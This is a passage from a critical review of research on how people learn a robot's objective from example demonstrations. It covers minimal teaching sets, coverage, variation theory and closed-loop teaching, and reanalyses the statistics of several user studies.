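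The test also favoured coverage, because a set with full coverage included an example of every strategy tested. In real traffic, the strategies don't occur equally often, and a passenger may care most about the rare cases.

No group saw the ideal learner's example with coverage added, so nobody can say how much of its poor result came from missing contrasts.

### What viewers might be doing

Huang and colleagues took the coverage results as a sign that people don't rely on IRL alone, and they suggest several alternatives.

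Viewers may copy from similar cases, like the imitators in Lage and colleagues' simulations. Huang points out that people seem to learn categories similarly, by comparing a new item with ones they remember.

Viewers may also predict the car's strategy before the details. They would first decide whether it will merge in front or behind, which requires having seen it do both, and only then consider how closely it will pass.

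Viewers may instead infer an objective with richer features than the car's own. For instance, a viewer might suppose that the objective penalizes being stuck behind another car but not being followed closely. Examples with a slow car ahead would then give the viewer little information about what the car does when another comes up from behind.

Full coverage would help under all of these accounts, so the follow-up study can't distinguish between them. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, provide some support for the idea that people think in strategies. They trained a neural network to compress the recent movements of a robot and a person into one of a small number of codes, such as eight. A second part of the network predicted the robot's next actions from the code and the current positions. With so few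 codes, each had to stand for a broad pattern, and many matched patterns that people would recognise, such as merging in front or staying in lane.

In a driving task and an obstacle course, participants' predictions were closer to this network's than to those of the alternatives Parekh and colleagues tried, which suggests that people predict motion coarsely. But the network starts from movement already under way, whereas Huang and colleagues' participants had to say what the car would do in traffic they had never seen. A viewer could classify a merge correctly once it has begun without being able to predict which merge the car would make.

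### Combining inference with copying

Huang wrote the copying model, and its hybrid with inference, as formulas. Let $\xi$ be a possible trajectory in a new environment $E$. A viewer who relies on inference alone considers it as likely as

$$I(\xi) = \sum_w P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\, P(\xi \mid w),$$

which averages over the objectives the viewer still believes in. A viewer who only copies rates it by its resemblance to the examples:

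$$C(\xi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(E, E_i)\, s(\xi, \xi_i).$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the two environments belong to the same class, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. The similarity $s$ is 0 if the two trajectories follow different strategies, and otherwise depends on how close together they run. (The dissertation sets $s$ equal to the distance between them, which would favour trajectories that are further apart. The accompanying explanation makes clear that Huang meant the reverse.)

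The hybrid model takes the smaller of the two predictions, $\min(I(\xi), C(\xi))$. Suppose a viewer has correctly inferred from other traffic that the car will probably merge behind, so that $I$ is 0.7, but has only seen it merge in front. Then $C$ is 0 for merging behind, and so is the hybrid prediction. Once the viewer has seen one merge behind, $C$ is positive and the inference can affect the prediction. If people work this way, a teacher needs to cover a strategy so that viewers consider it possible, and to give informative examples so that they learn when the car uses it.

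The hybrids' correlations with participants' ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, while neither inference nor copying alone exceeded 0.40. The best hybrid explains about 37% of the variation in the groups' average ratings, compared with 16% for copying, and the worst does no better than copying.

The improvement suggests that participants used both kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show that they combined them by taking the minimum. Multiplying $I$ by $C$ would also give unseen strategies a value of 0, and Huang reports no comparison with a product. The minimum also depends on the scales of $I$ and $C$. $I$ is an average of probabilities, whereas $C$ grows with every similar example in the set, so which of them is smaller can change as the set gets longer.

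### Variation theory

*Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (Booth, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) draws on the variation theory of learning, which grew out of classroom studies. The theory offers a more general reason to show contrasts, since it holds that people have to see an aspect of something vary before they can discern it. Showing a mud-free map to a viewer who never notices mud works on this principle.

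The theory prescribes an order of steps, which Booth and colleagues translate into robot behaviour:

1. In repetition, everything stays the same, so the viewer watches the robot act again in the same environment.
2. In contrast, one aspect changes and the rest stay fixed. If that aspect is the robot's way of choosing actions, the viewer sees robots that choose differently in the same environment.
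3. In generalisation, that aspect stays fixed and the rest vary, so the viewer watches the same robot in new environments.
4. In fusion, everything varies at once, as it does in the real world.

Booth and colleagues class Huang and colleagues' teaching as generalisation, because the car kept the same objective while the traffic changed. A minimal set for the ideal learner omits the first two steps, repetition and contrast, by design. It can't show contrast because a robot with a different objective would produce trajectories that aren't optimal for the true one, but the ideal learner computes those trajectories itself.

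Adding coverage doesn't supply this kind of contrast either. It shows the same car using different strategies, usually in traffic that differs in several ways at once. A viewer who sees the car merge in front of a slow neighbour and behind a fast one that started closer can't tell whether the car chose differently because of speed or distance. Two environments that differ only in the neighbour's speed would make the effect of speed clearer. Both examples could be optimal, but the coverage rule doesn't require such a pair.

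None of the 35 works on human-robot teaching that Booth and colleagues reviewed followed the whole sequence. Much of the support for the theory comes from subjects such as mathematics and vocabulary, where teachers decide which aspects matter. Booth and colleagues concede that the theory includes no method for identifying those aspects for a robot. They also cite work in which viewers misjudged a program's competence when they saw too little variation and became confused when they saw too much.

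### Experiments that show the wrong behaviour too

Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023), in *Varying How We Teach*, tested the contrast step on people learning how a robot arm moves. The arm turned its joints one at a time, starting with the wrist, which looks unnatural. In six test scenarios, participants had to pick this movement out of three videos with the same start and end. One of the other videos showed a natural, human-like movement, and the other showed a movement that started with the shoulder.

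One group of 18 had no teaching. A second group, of 19, watched the arm move correctly to 14 different targets. A third, of 21, saw only seven of those targets, but each time the correct movement appeared next to the shoulder-first one, with a label showing which was correct.

| Teaching | All six scenarios | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | | |
| Correct movements only | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
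| Correct and incorrect movements side by side | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

Contrast seemed to make up for seeing half as many targets, particularly in new settings. The two taught groups differed significantly in new settings ($p = 0.01$) but not overall ($p = 0.08$). Both $p$-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The test for new settings also has 78 degrees of freedom, although the two groups had only 40 people in total. Horter and colleagues therefore seem to have counted each person twice, once for new starting positions and once for new end positions, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

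The contrast group also had an advantage in the test, because one of the two wrong answers was the shoulder-first movement they had already seen labelled as incorrect. They may have learned to reject that movement without understanding the correct one any better. A test with a new kind of wrong movement would show whether they had. The arm also moved its joints in a fixed order, with no trade-offs for participants to work out, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to teaching an objective. *Helping People Predict Agent Behaviors by Operationalizing the Variation Theory of Learning* applies the approach to a robot arm that moves objects and to simulated highway driving, which is closer to Huang and colleagues' setting.

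Contrast may help with some judgements and not others. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants judged whether an update had improved a program's behaviour. Those who saw examples chosen to highlight the main differences were best at judging whether it had improved in general, across 18 game boards, ahead of those who saw the board that had prompted the update ($p = 0.003$) and those who saw random boards ($p < 0.0001$). But those who saw the board that had prompted the update were best at judging whether the program had improved on that board. All the participants were comparing two versions of a program, which is easier to do from a visible difference than predicting what one robot will do.

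Narayan's experiment with delivery and skateboard robots found no clear benefit from showing wrong behaviour. In the practice tests, 12 participants saw an incorrect trajectory, explained what was wrong with it and then corrected it. Narayan chose these trajectories from earlier participants' common mistakes, so each one contrasted the robot's behaviour with a plausible misunderstanding. Another 13 participants predicted the robot's path and explained their reasoning, and 14 only predicted it.

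The three groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly, either straight after the lesson ($p = 0.53$) or a day or so later ($p = 0.87$), when 30 of the 39 participants returned. The group that only made predictions got slightly worse between the two tests, while the other two improved. Narayan takes this as a sign that those two retained more, but the changes did not differ significantly between groups either ($p = 0.59$ for correct paths and $p = 0.23$ for how far the paths fell short of the best score).

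With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of roughly one standard deviation or more. The comparison group also saw contrasts, because participants in every group saw their own path next to the robot's whenever they got a practice test wrong. Narayan therefore tested whether adding a prepared mistake helps people who already see their own mistakes corrected. Viewers of a fixed minimal set see neither prepared mistakes nor corrections of their own.

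## Experiments that choose examples by what the viewer expects

A robot can use viewers' expectations by correcting their mistakes or by choosing each example to contradict what they expect. Lee, Admoni and Simmons worked towards combining the two in studies published in 2021, 2022 and 2024, all with robots on small grid maps. They adapted SCOT, the set-cover method for building minimal sets, to people.

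### SCOT's examples against less informative ones

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first showed people SCOT's sets unchanged. With three features and a weight vector scaled to length 1, every possible objective is a point on the surface of a sphere. Each example rules out the objectives for which it isn't optimal, so they measured how informative an example is by the area that remains. The smaller that area, the more the ideal learner learns. They suspected that more informative examples are also harder for people, because these examples are close to the point where the robot would switch to a different choice.

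The 54 participants learned about three domains, which are families of maps that share one objective. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud if the detour was short, one chose between two goals, and one could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes and colours stood in for things like mud, so that participants couldn't guess the objective's weights from everyday knowledge. Participants then entered the path they expected the robot to take in six new maps per domain. An answer was correct if it scored as well as the best path.

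A group of 18 saw SCOT's set, which had two or three examples per domain. The two other groups saw the same number of examples, but theirs left a larger area. The SCOT group got 61% of the paths right, compared with 65% and 67% in the other groups, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.30$). Participants also tended to rate examples as less informative when those examples revealed more to the ideal learner ($p = 0.04$).

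If people learned like the ideal learner, the SCOT group should have done best. But with groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 percentage points or more, judging by the spread the reported statistics imply. In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a dissertation that covers all three studies, Lee (2024) describes this result as confirming that SCOT's examples led to the poorest learning, but the $p$-value doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

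The researchers suggested that two or three examples were too few and that redundant ones might have helped. They couldn't test this with sets of equal size. In the second part of the study, however, 108 other people saw five examples per domain, including SCOT's, so the extra two or three were redundant for the ideal learner. The researchers don't compare the two parts, but their averages make it possible:

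| Examples per domain | Participants | Correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| SCOT's two or three | 18 | 61% |
| Equally many, moderately informative | 18 | 65% |
| Equally many, least informative | 18 | 67% |
| Five, including SCOT's | 108 | about 64% |

This is the closest any of the three studies comes to comparing a minimal set with a larger one, and the difference is small and imprecise. By a rough estimate, the extra examples could have done anything from lowering scores by 3 points to raising them by 9. Half of the 108 participants saw deliberately cluttered maps, which probably lowered their average a little. The extra examples were new maps rather than repeats, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of presenting the same example twice.

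### Simpler examples first, and simpler pictures

The second part tested two changes to SCOT. One was scaffolding, an education term for support that lets learners complete a task they couldn't yet do alone. Here it meant ordering the examples from simple to complex. The researchers sorted the 25,600 possible delivery examples into six clusters by area, drew candidates from every other cluster, and showed them from the largest area to the smallest, with SCOT's own examples last. A second group saw the same sequence backwards, and a third saw only highly informative examples.

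Overall, the forward and backward groups scored almost the same ($p = 0.98$). On the hardest tests, people who had seen only highly informative examples got 46% right, compared with 34% for those who had started with simple ones ($p = 0.05$). Lee and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 paper that this ordering had produced no significant learning gain.

One reason may be that area is a poor measure of how hard an example is for people. In some maps, the robot ended the game at once because finishing the task would have lost more points than it gained. Such an example usually ruled out only half the sphere, so the method classed it as simple. But people in pilot tests found it hard to understand, perhaps because they were looking for the best way to do the task and hadn't considered that the robot might not do it at all. The area also doesn't account for what a viewer has already learned,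 so a second showing of an example is rated as informative as the first.

The other change was visual. For half of the participants, the method chose maps with little clutter, each as similar as possible to the one before. The other half saw cluttered maps that differed in many ways. The simpler maps raised scores on hard tests from 31% to 45% ($p < 0.001$) but made no significant difference on easier tests or overall ($p = 0.13$).

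If two maps differ only in one patch of mud, a viewer who notices the patch can easily see why the robot changed its route. But participants could not rewatch earlier examples, and some thought they had seen the robot do two different things on the same map. A strict eliminator who made this mistake would have to reject every objective that doesn't score both routes equally. Participants also rated the simpler sets as more puzzling and more effortful. In the later studies, the researchers let people rewatch examples.

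When Lee later re-analysed the results by domain, order and visual simplification each had a significant effect on hard tests only for the skateboard robot.

### Alternatives that no viewer would consider

Lee and colleagues' next change concerned the counterfactuals, which standard IRL generates by changing a single action on the robot's path.

Suppose a viewer has seen the delivery robot take two extra steps to avoid mud. The next map has two patches of mud, and avoiding them takes four extra steps. The viewer knows that mud is bad but not how bad, and may well expect another detour. Instead, the robot takes the direct route. (This route must cross only one patch, because the robot would lose 6 points by crossing both and only 4 by taking the detour.) The example is informative because it contradicts what the viewer expected.

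A one-action change doesn't produce that detour. In one alternative Lee and colleagues show, the robot steps around the mud and then walks through mud anyway, which makes no sense under any objective in this domain. Standard IRL can therefore overrate an example by counting alternatives nobody would think of, and underrate it by leaving out the one the viewer has in mind. One-action changes are usually enough for the ideal learner, since longer deviations often add only redundant constraints.

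The alternative method starts from a region of objectives that the viewer might believe in, such as all those that penalize steps. It then works as follows:

1. Sample a number of objectives from the region.
2. For every possible example, compute the path that each sampled objective would lead the viewer to expect.
3. Turn each difference between the expected path and the robot's actual path into a constraint on the weights.
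4. Show the example whose constraints shrink the region most.
5. Cut the region down accordingly, take new samples from it, and repeat until no example shrinks it further.

The score in step 4 is the region's area before the example divided by its area afterwards. Lee prefers this ratio to the difference between the two areas because a viewer may already know one weight well and another badly. The region is then long and narrow, so an example that shortens it a lot removes only a small area.

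For the earlier delivery robot with 16 candidates, this method would choose the same four examples as greedy elimination. It would start with B and D, which each contradict half of the candidates, and then add A and C. It would never show B twice, because every candidate that remains after B matches what the robot does there. The method changes which alternatives it considers but still assumes that viewers draw every conclusion from the examples. If a viewer doesn't understand B, the method still chooses the later examples as if they had.

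### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues compared this method with their 2021 method in an experiment with 216 people, four of whom they later excluded. They also tested a second kind of scaffolding, which introduces features gradually, first mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and finally all three together. This made four groups of about 53 people each. Every group saw five examples about a delivery robot, five about a robot crossing two kinds of tile, and seven about a skateboard robot.

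All the groups saw the same number of examples, and every set left the same final area. The experiment therefore compares different choices and orders of examples that would teach the ideal learner the same amount. It doesn't test whether people need more examples.

The new method had no significant effect overall ($p = 0.49$). It lowered the share of correct paths on easy tests from 90% to 83% ($p = 0.002$) and raised it on hard tests from 37% to 44% ($p = 0.048$). People taught with it also reported more mental effort and rewatched the examples slightly more often.

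Introducing features gradually had no significant effect on the share of correct paths ($p = 0.18$). But the four groups' results are more informative than these averages:

| How the robot chose examples | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| By the viewer's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
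| By the viewer's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The whole loss on easy tests comes from the group that saw surprising examples about all the features at once, which did significantly worse on those tests than each of the other groups. Gradual introduction may therefore help when the examples are surprising, even though it made no difference on average. The loss could also be a side effect of the design. In two of the three domains, the researchers chose examples for this group that offered about 70% of the largest possible gain, because its set would otherwise have been smaller than the other groups' sets.

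Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples differed too much from what people expected. These examples also taught most of what the easy tests required, while later ones helped with the hard tests. If participants remembered the later examples better, they would do well on hard tests without understanding the objective more precisely. One chapter of Lee's dissertation opens by reversing this pattern, but others give it correctly. When Lee analysed the domains separately, test scores again differed significantly only in the skateboard domain. There, the share of correct paths with the new method rose from 27% to 49% on hard tests and fell from 77% to 59% on easy ones. The increase in reported mental effort, however, was significant only for the robot crossing tiles.

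### Tests, feedback and remedial examples

If the teacher moves on too quickly, it can find out by testing the viewer. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, also by Lee, Simmons and Admoni, divides the objective into small lessons, such as the lower and upper limits on the mud penalty. Each lesson follows a cycle:

1. The robot shows examples that establish these limits.
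2. The viewer predicts the robot's path in a diagnostic test, on a map that looks different from the examples and contains distracting clutter.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the viewer sees how it differs from the correct path. The robot then gives a remedial example, a visually simple one aimed at the missed point, followed by another test.
4. If the viewer fails again, further tests and corrections follow, without new examples, until the viewer gets one right.

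Suppose a viewer missed B in the earlier delivery set and, in a test, predicts that the robot will take a four-step detour. This implies that the viewer thinks the mud penalty is at least 4, and the robot can use this to choose which limit to teach again.

The teacher also needs to represent a viewer who has seen B but not learned from it. The 2022 model treats B as proof that the penalty is at most 4. If the viewer's answer then implies a penalty above 4, no objective fits both B and the answer, so the model has no beliefs left to attribute to the viewer. The closed-loop teacher instead uses the graded model that Narayan later adopted, in which unlikely beliefs lose probability gradually. If an answer is very unexpected, the teacher adds new possible beliefs that would explain it.

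Each wrong prediction gives the teacher a counterfactual that the viewer had in mind, rather than one sampled from a model. The correction also shows this counterfactual next to the robot's path.

### What the 43% reduction compares

The researchers measured learning by regret, the number of points the robot would lose by following the viewer's prediction instead of its own best path:

$$\text{regret} = w^{*\top}\phi(\xi^*) - w^{*\top}\phi(\hat\xi),$$

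where $w^*$ stands for the true weights, $\xi^*$ for the best path and $\hat\xi$ for the predicted one. In B's environment, a viewer who expects the detour has a regret of 1, because the detour costs 4 extra points and the mud costs 3. A viewer who adds six pointless steps to the right route has a regret of 6.

The researchers recruited 206 people and kept 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw only examples, the second also took diagnostic tests with corrections, and the third went through the full cycle. The table gives the average regret per test, along with results from two more groups in Lee's follow-up study.

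| Teaching | Delivery | Skateboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and corrections | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Full cycle | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Weights given as numbers | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| Full cycle plus the numbers | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The full cycle reduced regret by 43% compared with examples alone, from 0.42 to 0.24 ($p = 0.027$). The examples-only baseline used the 2022 selection method without tests. Its number of examples matched the median number of interactions in the full cycle, where each example and each test counted as one interaction. This gave 11 examples for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot, so the baseline was not a minimal set. The 2022 experiment had used only five and seven examples for similar robots.

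The experiment therefore measures whether part of a long lesson is better spent on tests and corrections than on more examples. It doesn't show whether the baseline group benefited from seeing so many examples, because no group saw a shorter set.

The full cycle also differs from the baseline in several ways at once, because it adds tests, corrections and remedial examples and adapts to each viewer. The groups match only in their median number of interactions, so people who struggled in the full cycle could get more teaching than anyone in the baseline group. The middle group helps to separate these causes because it added only tests and corrections. Its regret was 0.29, most of the way from the baseline's level to the full cycle's 0.24, but it did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

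Lee's dissertation gives two more reasons for caution. The researchers first compared the groups on whether predictions were right or wrong, as in the two earlier studies, and found no significant difference. They then chose regret as a finer measure, which was reasonable but gave them a second chance to find an effect. Correcting for two measures would raise the $p$-value to about 0.05. They also ran the full-cycle group first, because they needed its median number of interactions to design the other two groups, so the three groups may differ in ways unrelated to the teaching.

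Regret can fall without the share of correct predictions rising, because regret is small whenever the predicted and actual routes have nearly equal scores, even if they look completely different. A person standing on the route the robot actually takes would still be surprised. The study gives some evidence that the full cycle lowers regret, but no good evidence that it makes mistakes rarer.

With the weights scaled to length 1, a wasted step also adds more regret for the skateboard robot on foot (about 0.72) than for the delivery robot (about 0.21). The skateboard domain therefore counts for more in the combined average, and it was the only one in which the full cycle did significantly better than examples alone. Lee reports that dividing regret by the best possible score left the significant findings unchanged. The skateboard robot may also be harder to understand, because picking up the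 board is worthwhile only if the rest of the journey is long enough. Narayan, who built on this teaching loop, found that the complexity of a robot's behaviour affected how well people learned it.

Many participants could not reconstruct the objective itself. When Lee and colleagues asked them to guess the weights, 59% of the full-cycle group got all the signs right for the delivery robot and 54% for the skateboard robot. In the group that saw only examples, the figures were 52% and 55%. Getting a sign wrong means, for example, thinking that the robot gains points from something it avoids.

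### Giving people the numbers instead

The follow-up study tested the suspicion that people would struggle to predict a robot from its weights alone. One group saw the weights as numbers and bars, without any examples, and kept them in view during the tests. Another got the numbers as well as the full cycle. The numbers-only group had an average regret of 0.66, far above the 0.24 of the full-cycle group ($p < 0.001$), even though it knew the objective exactly. (The full-cycle group's results match those of the first study, so Lee probably reused that group's data.)

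A viewer therefore has to identify the robot's objective and also work out what the robot will do given that objective, which the ideal learner does without error. A minimal set could fail at this second step even if the viewer drew every conclusion about the objective correctly. But the numbers-only group also missed practice with the maps, and its disadvantage compared with the full cycle was not significant for the simpler delivery robot ($p = 0.08$). The numbers-only participants nevertheless rated their own understanding higher than the full-cycle group did.

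This overconfidence is a reason not to let viewers decide alone when to stop learning, but they may still be good at saying what they want to see. Qian and Unhelkar (2022) found in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* that interactive teaching can reduce the time people need to form an accurate picture of a program's behaviour. According to Lee, a mix of examples chosen by the program and examples requested by participants worked best in that study.

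### Teaching several people at once

A robot that joins a rescue team may have to teach everyone with the same examples. Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023) extended the closed-loop method to this case in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*. The robot can choose examples for the member who knows least, for the one who knows most, or for the group as a whole. They describe the group either by its common knowledge, which every member has, or by its joint knowledge, which at least one member has. They planned an experiment with people but reported no results.

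In *Understanding Robot Minds*, Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 300 simulated teams of three. Teaching a team together took an average of 7.7 rounds of examples, tests and feedback, compared with 17.1 for teaching its members one after another. If 17.1 is the total for all three, each member needed about 5.7 rounds when taught alone. Group teaching would then save the robot time but take more of each learner's time.

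The choice of whose knowledge to target had no significant effect on the number of rounds ($p = 0.74$) or on how much the team knew at the end ($p = 0.16$), though the best choice seemed to depend on the mix of learners. Because the robot moved on only when every member had learned the current lesson, faster members saw examples that were redundant for them but necessary for someone else.

To make the simulated learners realistic, Jayaraman and colleagues fitted them to data from people taught with an earlier version of the closed-loop method. After an example, a novice gave about 70% of the weight to objectives on the side of the boundary consistent with it and a proficient learner gave about 81%, whereas the ideal learner would give 100%.

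Treating these shares as simple likelihoods gives a rough estimate of how much repetition such viewers would need. For the earlier delivery robot with its four examples, a novice would need to see each example five times (20 showings in total) before their belief in the true objective exceeded 0.9, and a proficient learner would need to see each three times (12 showings). The calculation assumes that every showing counts as fresh evidence and that learners don't improve with feedback, although the simulated learners did. The fitted shares also depend on a model in which repetition helps, so they aren't evidence that it does.

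## What viewers say about how they reason from examples

Minimal sets assume that viewers infer the robot's objective, as even the novices in those simulations do, but people may instead predict that the robot will repeat what it did in similar examples. Two studies asked people how they had made their predictions, and the answers depended heavily on the domain.

### Matching charts in an unfamiliar domain

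In their 2019 paper, Lage and colleagues simulated mismatched learners, then ran an experiment with 147 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one set of examples from either the treatment simulator or the gridworld. About half saw an objective set, built with SCOT for the IRL learner, and the others saw a copying set, built for the imitator. Within each domain, both sets had the same number of situations, so size can't explain a difference between them. The objective sets weren't minimal, because Lage and colleagues fixed their size.

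Participants practised on three situations, predicted the program's action in nine more, and then described how they had decided. The examples stayed on the screen next to the questions, so participants could go back to any they had overlooked.

In the treatment simulator, participants saw bar charts of six blood measurements and the drugs the program had given. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements. Of the 72 participants in this domain, 78% described some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar chart. Only one described anything like inferring an objective. Participants with the copying set got 45% of the actions right, compared with 33% for those with the objective set ($p < 0.001$) and 25% expected from guessing.

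The scores are evidence in their own right, because Lage and colleagues had also run their two simulated learners on the same nine test situations:

| Domain | Set | People | Program that copies | Program that infers an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment simulator | Copying | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Treatment simulator | Objective | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Gridworld | Copying | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
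| Gridworld | Objective | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

In the treatment simulator, people did better with the copying set, as did the program that copies but not the one that infers. This matches how people described their reasoning. But Lage and colleagues picked only one set of each kind, by hand, so the result may be partly due to those particular examples.

The two sets also differed in variety. The copying set showed 12 separate situations, while the objective set showed four courses of treatment, each three steps long. Consecutive blood tests probably look alike, so someone with the objective set would have fewer distinct cases to compare with. If so, the objective set covered too few situations for a viewer who copies, and showing it twice would not have helped.

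Participants may also have copied because they had little choice. Inferring an objective from a treatment requires knowing what the other drugs would have done, and the examples didn't show that. One participant wrote that they couldn't tell whether a tall bar was good or bad. Lage and colleagues had picked this domain partly because they expected its complexity to discourage inference. The 78% was measured in a task where inferring an objective is very hard, so it is little evidence of what people do when it's easy.

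### Inferring a destination in the gridworld

In the gridworld, where each tile colour was worth between −100 and 100 points, the two sets did equally well, with 38% and 37% of actions right. (Lage and colleagues report a two-sided $p$-value of 0.24, but their figures seem to match a one-sided test. A two-sided one would give about 0.5, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

Of the 75 participants in this domain, 20 described inferring some kind of objective and 11 described copying. Those who described an objective got 66% of the actions right, compared with 27% for those who described copying, a significant difference despite the small numbers. The remaining answers were too vague to classify, and the overall averages imply that the people who gave them also scored about 27%.

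This doesn't prove that inferring an objective causes better predictions. Lage and colleagues didn't assign participants to reason in a particular way, and someone who had worked out what the program was doing would score well and be able to state its objective.

Most of these 20 people also don't seem to have inferred trade-offs. Lage and colleagues published every answer, and 16 of the 20 mention blue tiles, usually as the program's goal. Only one participant mentions ranking the colours. If blue was the most valuable colour, a participant who assumed the program would take the shortest route to blue would often be right without knowing how bad the other colours were. SCOT chooses examples to pin down those other values.

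That may be why people who described an objective did no better with the objective set than with the copying set. Either set is enough for a viewer who only needs to notice that the program keeps stopping on blue. The program that infers an objective got all nine test situations right with the objective set and only two with the copying set. A gap that large would probably have shown up among people too, even in groups of 12 and 8.

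The example set people saw may also have influenced how they reasoned. In the published list, 12 people with the objective set describe an objective and 4 describe copying. Among those with the copying set, 8 describe an objective and 10 describe copying. (The list marks 14 people as copying, but the comparison of scores includes only 11, perhaps because it leaves out three who followed the general direction of the arrows.) An imbalance this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of an influence. An influence is plausible, though, because the objective set showed six connected routes of four moves each, and a destination is easier to spot from a route than from scattered single moves.

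The classification is rough. One researcher sorted the answers and a second checked the result, which is weaker than having two people sort them independently. Some decisions also look arbitrary. For example, a participant who went by the surrounding arrows was classified as copying, while one who looked at what the program did in the surrounding squares was classified as unclear.

### Features that viewers add themselves

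Lage and colleagues told participants that the gridworld program navigated only by tile colour, but some used position anyway. One thought the program was heading for the centre of the screen, and others followed the direction most nearby arrows pointed. In the treatment simulator, some participants compared the heights of individual bars and others the overall shape of the chart, so two people who both copied from the most similar example could disagree about which example that was.

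A minimal set does little to prevent this, because it rules out wrong objectives built from the features its designer listed, but not those that involve a feature the viewer has added. Suppose a viewer suspects that the delivery robot prefers the left side of the map, and the robot happens to keep left in both mud examples. The viewer can then explain both examples without any penalty for mud. Mirror images of the two maps would refute this explanation, because the robot would keep right. But the ideal learner never considers sides, so the mirrored maps are redundant for it and SCOT would leave them out. Repeating the original maps would only make the viewer more confident in the wrong explanation.

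Huang's simulated passengers overlooked a feature that affected how the car drove, whereas these participants took an irrelevant feature into account. Nobody appears to have simulated how this affects what people learn from a minimal set of examples.

### Explanations in terms of costs and rewards

Narayan collected much more detailed descriptions in the 2025 experiment with delivery and skateboard robots. The 25 participants who had to explain their answers to the practice tests wrote 363 explanations. The other 14 only made predictions, so nothing is known about how they reasoned.

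Narayan sorted the explanations into five categories and classed each person by the category they used most:

| Main kind of explanation | What it refers to | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Features, what they cost or bring, and how they trade off | 15 |
| Procedural | The task or its instructions, such as reaching the goal | 4 |
| Understanding | The person's own confidence or confusion | 3 |
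| Imitation | Earlier demonstrations or tests | 2 |
| Other | None of these | 1 |

Two coders agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations they both sorted. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. Narayan calls this moderate. It leaves some doubt about the category of any single explanation, but less about a person's most frequent category.

Many of these people did write about trade-offs. One decided that a detour to the recharge station wasn't worth the extra distance. Another described a prediction as "testing my theory of green's value", where green stood for the station. The correction would show whether the theory was right, so that participant was using the practice test as an experiment, which someone viewing a fixed set of examples can't do.

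Narayan concludes that the explanations validate the assumption that people learn a robot's behaviour by something like IRL. They support it for this kind of lesson, and more strongly than the gridworld answers do, because these people wrote about costs as well as destinations. But with only 25 people, the true share of reward reasoners could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The lesson also encouraged such reasoning by teaching one trade-off at a time. Twelve of the 25 had to say what was wrong with an incorrect path, which is hard to do without mentioning a cost. Having to explain oneself may also change how one reasons, and educational researchers recommend it for that purpose.

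People who reasoned mainly about rewards predicted the robots' behavior better than most others, both right after the lesson and a day or so later. Narayan reports no significance test, and one would have had little power with only two imitators. The one person in the "other" category did about as well as the reward reasoners, and better on some measures. The comparison is also partly circular, because the "understanding" category includes people who wrote that they were confused and so could be expected to do badly.

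The thesis's abstract presents better memory of the robots' behaviour as a benefit of explaining one's reasoning and seeing incorrect demonstrations, but the differences between groups were not significant. Five of the 13 people who only explained their own answers also dropped out before the delayed test, compared with two of the 14 who explained nothing. If those five were mostly people who had struggled, their group's average would have risen without anyone remembering more. Narayan estimates that a follow-up would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

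The choice of robot had a clearer effect than the way people practised. Straight after the lesson, participants correctly predicted significantly more paths for the delivery robot than for the skateboard robot ($p = 0.015$), and their mistakes with the delivery robot also lost fewer points in both tests. Narayan attributes this to the skateboard robot's closer trade-offs. People can evidently reason about rewards and still fail when two routes have nearly equal scores, and the examples in a minimal set tend to involve such routes.

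### How well people can report their own reasoning

Both studies depend on people knowing how they reached their predictions, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people know this kind of thing. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested the question on choices between homes to rent and between films. Participants made 100 choices between options that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used any of three shortcuts. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to each person's choices.

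People were good at reporting what had mattered to them. In the three studies that tested this, reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at an average of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57. People were less good at reporting how they had turned the weights into a choice. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it.

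Whether someone infers an objective or copies an example concerns their method, so the weaker result is probably more relevant. A viewer might pick the route that looks most like an earlier example and then cite the penalty for mud as the reason. Another might write that they "compared it with the examples" when they had used the examples to work out an objective. Participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments also answered precise questions about their own preferences and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, whereas Lage and colleagues asked a single open question after participants had made all their predictions.

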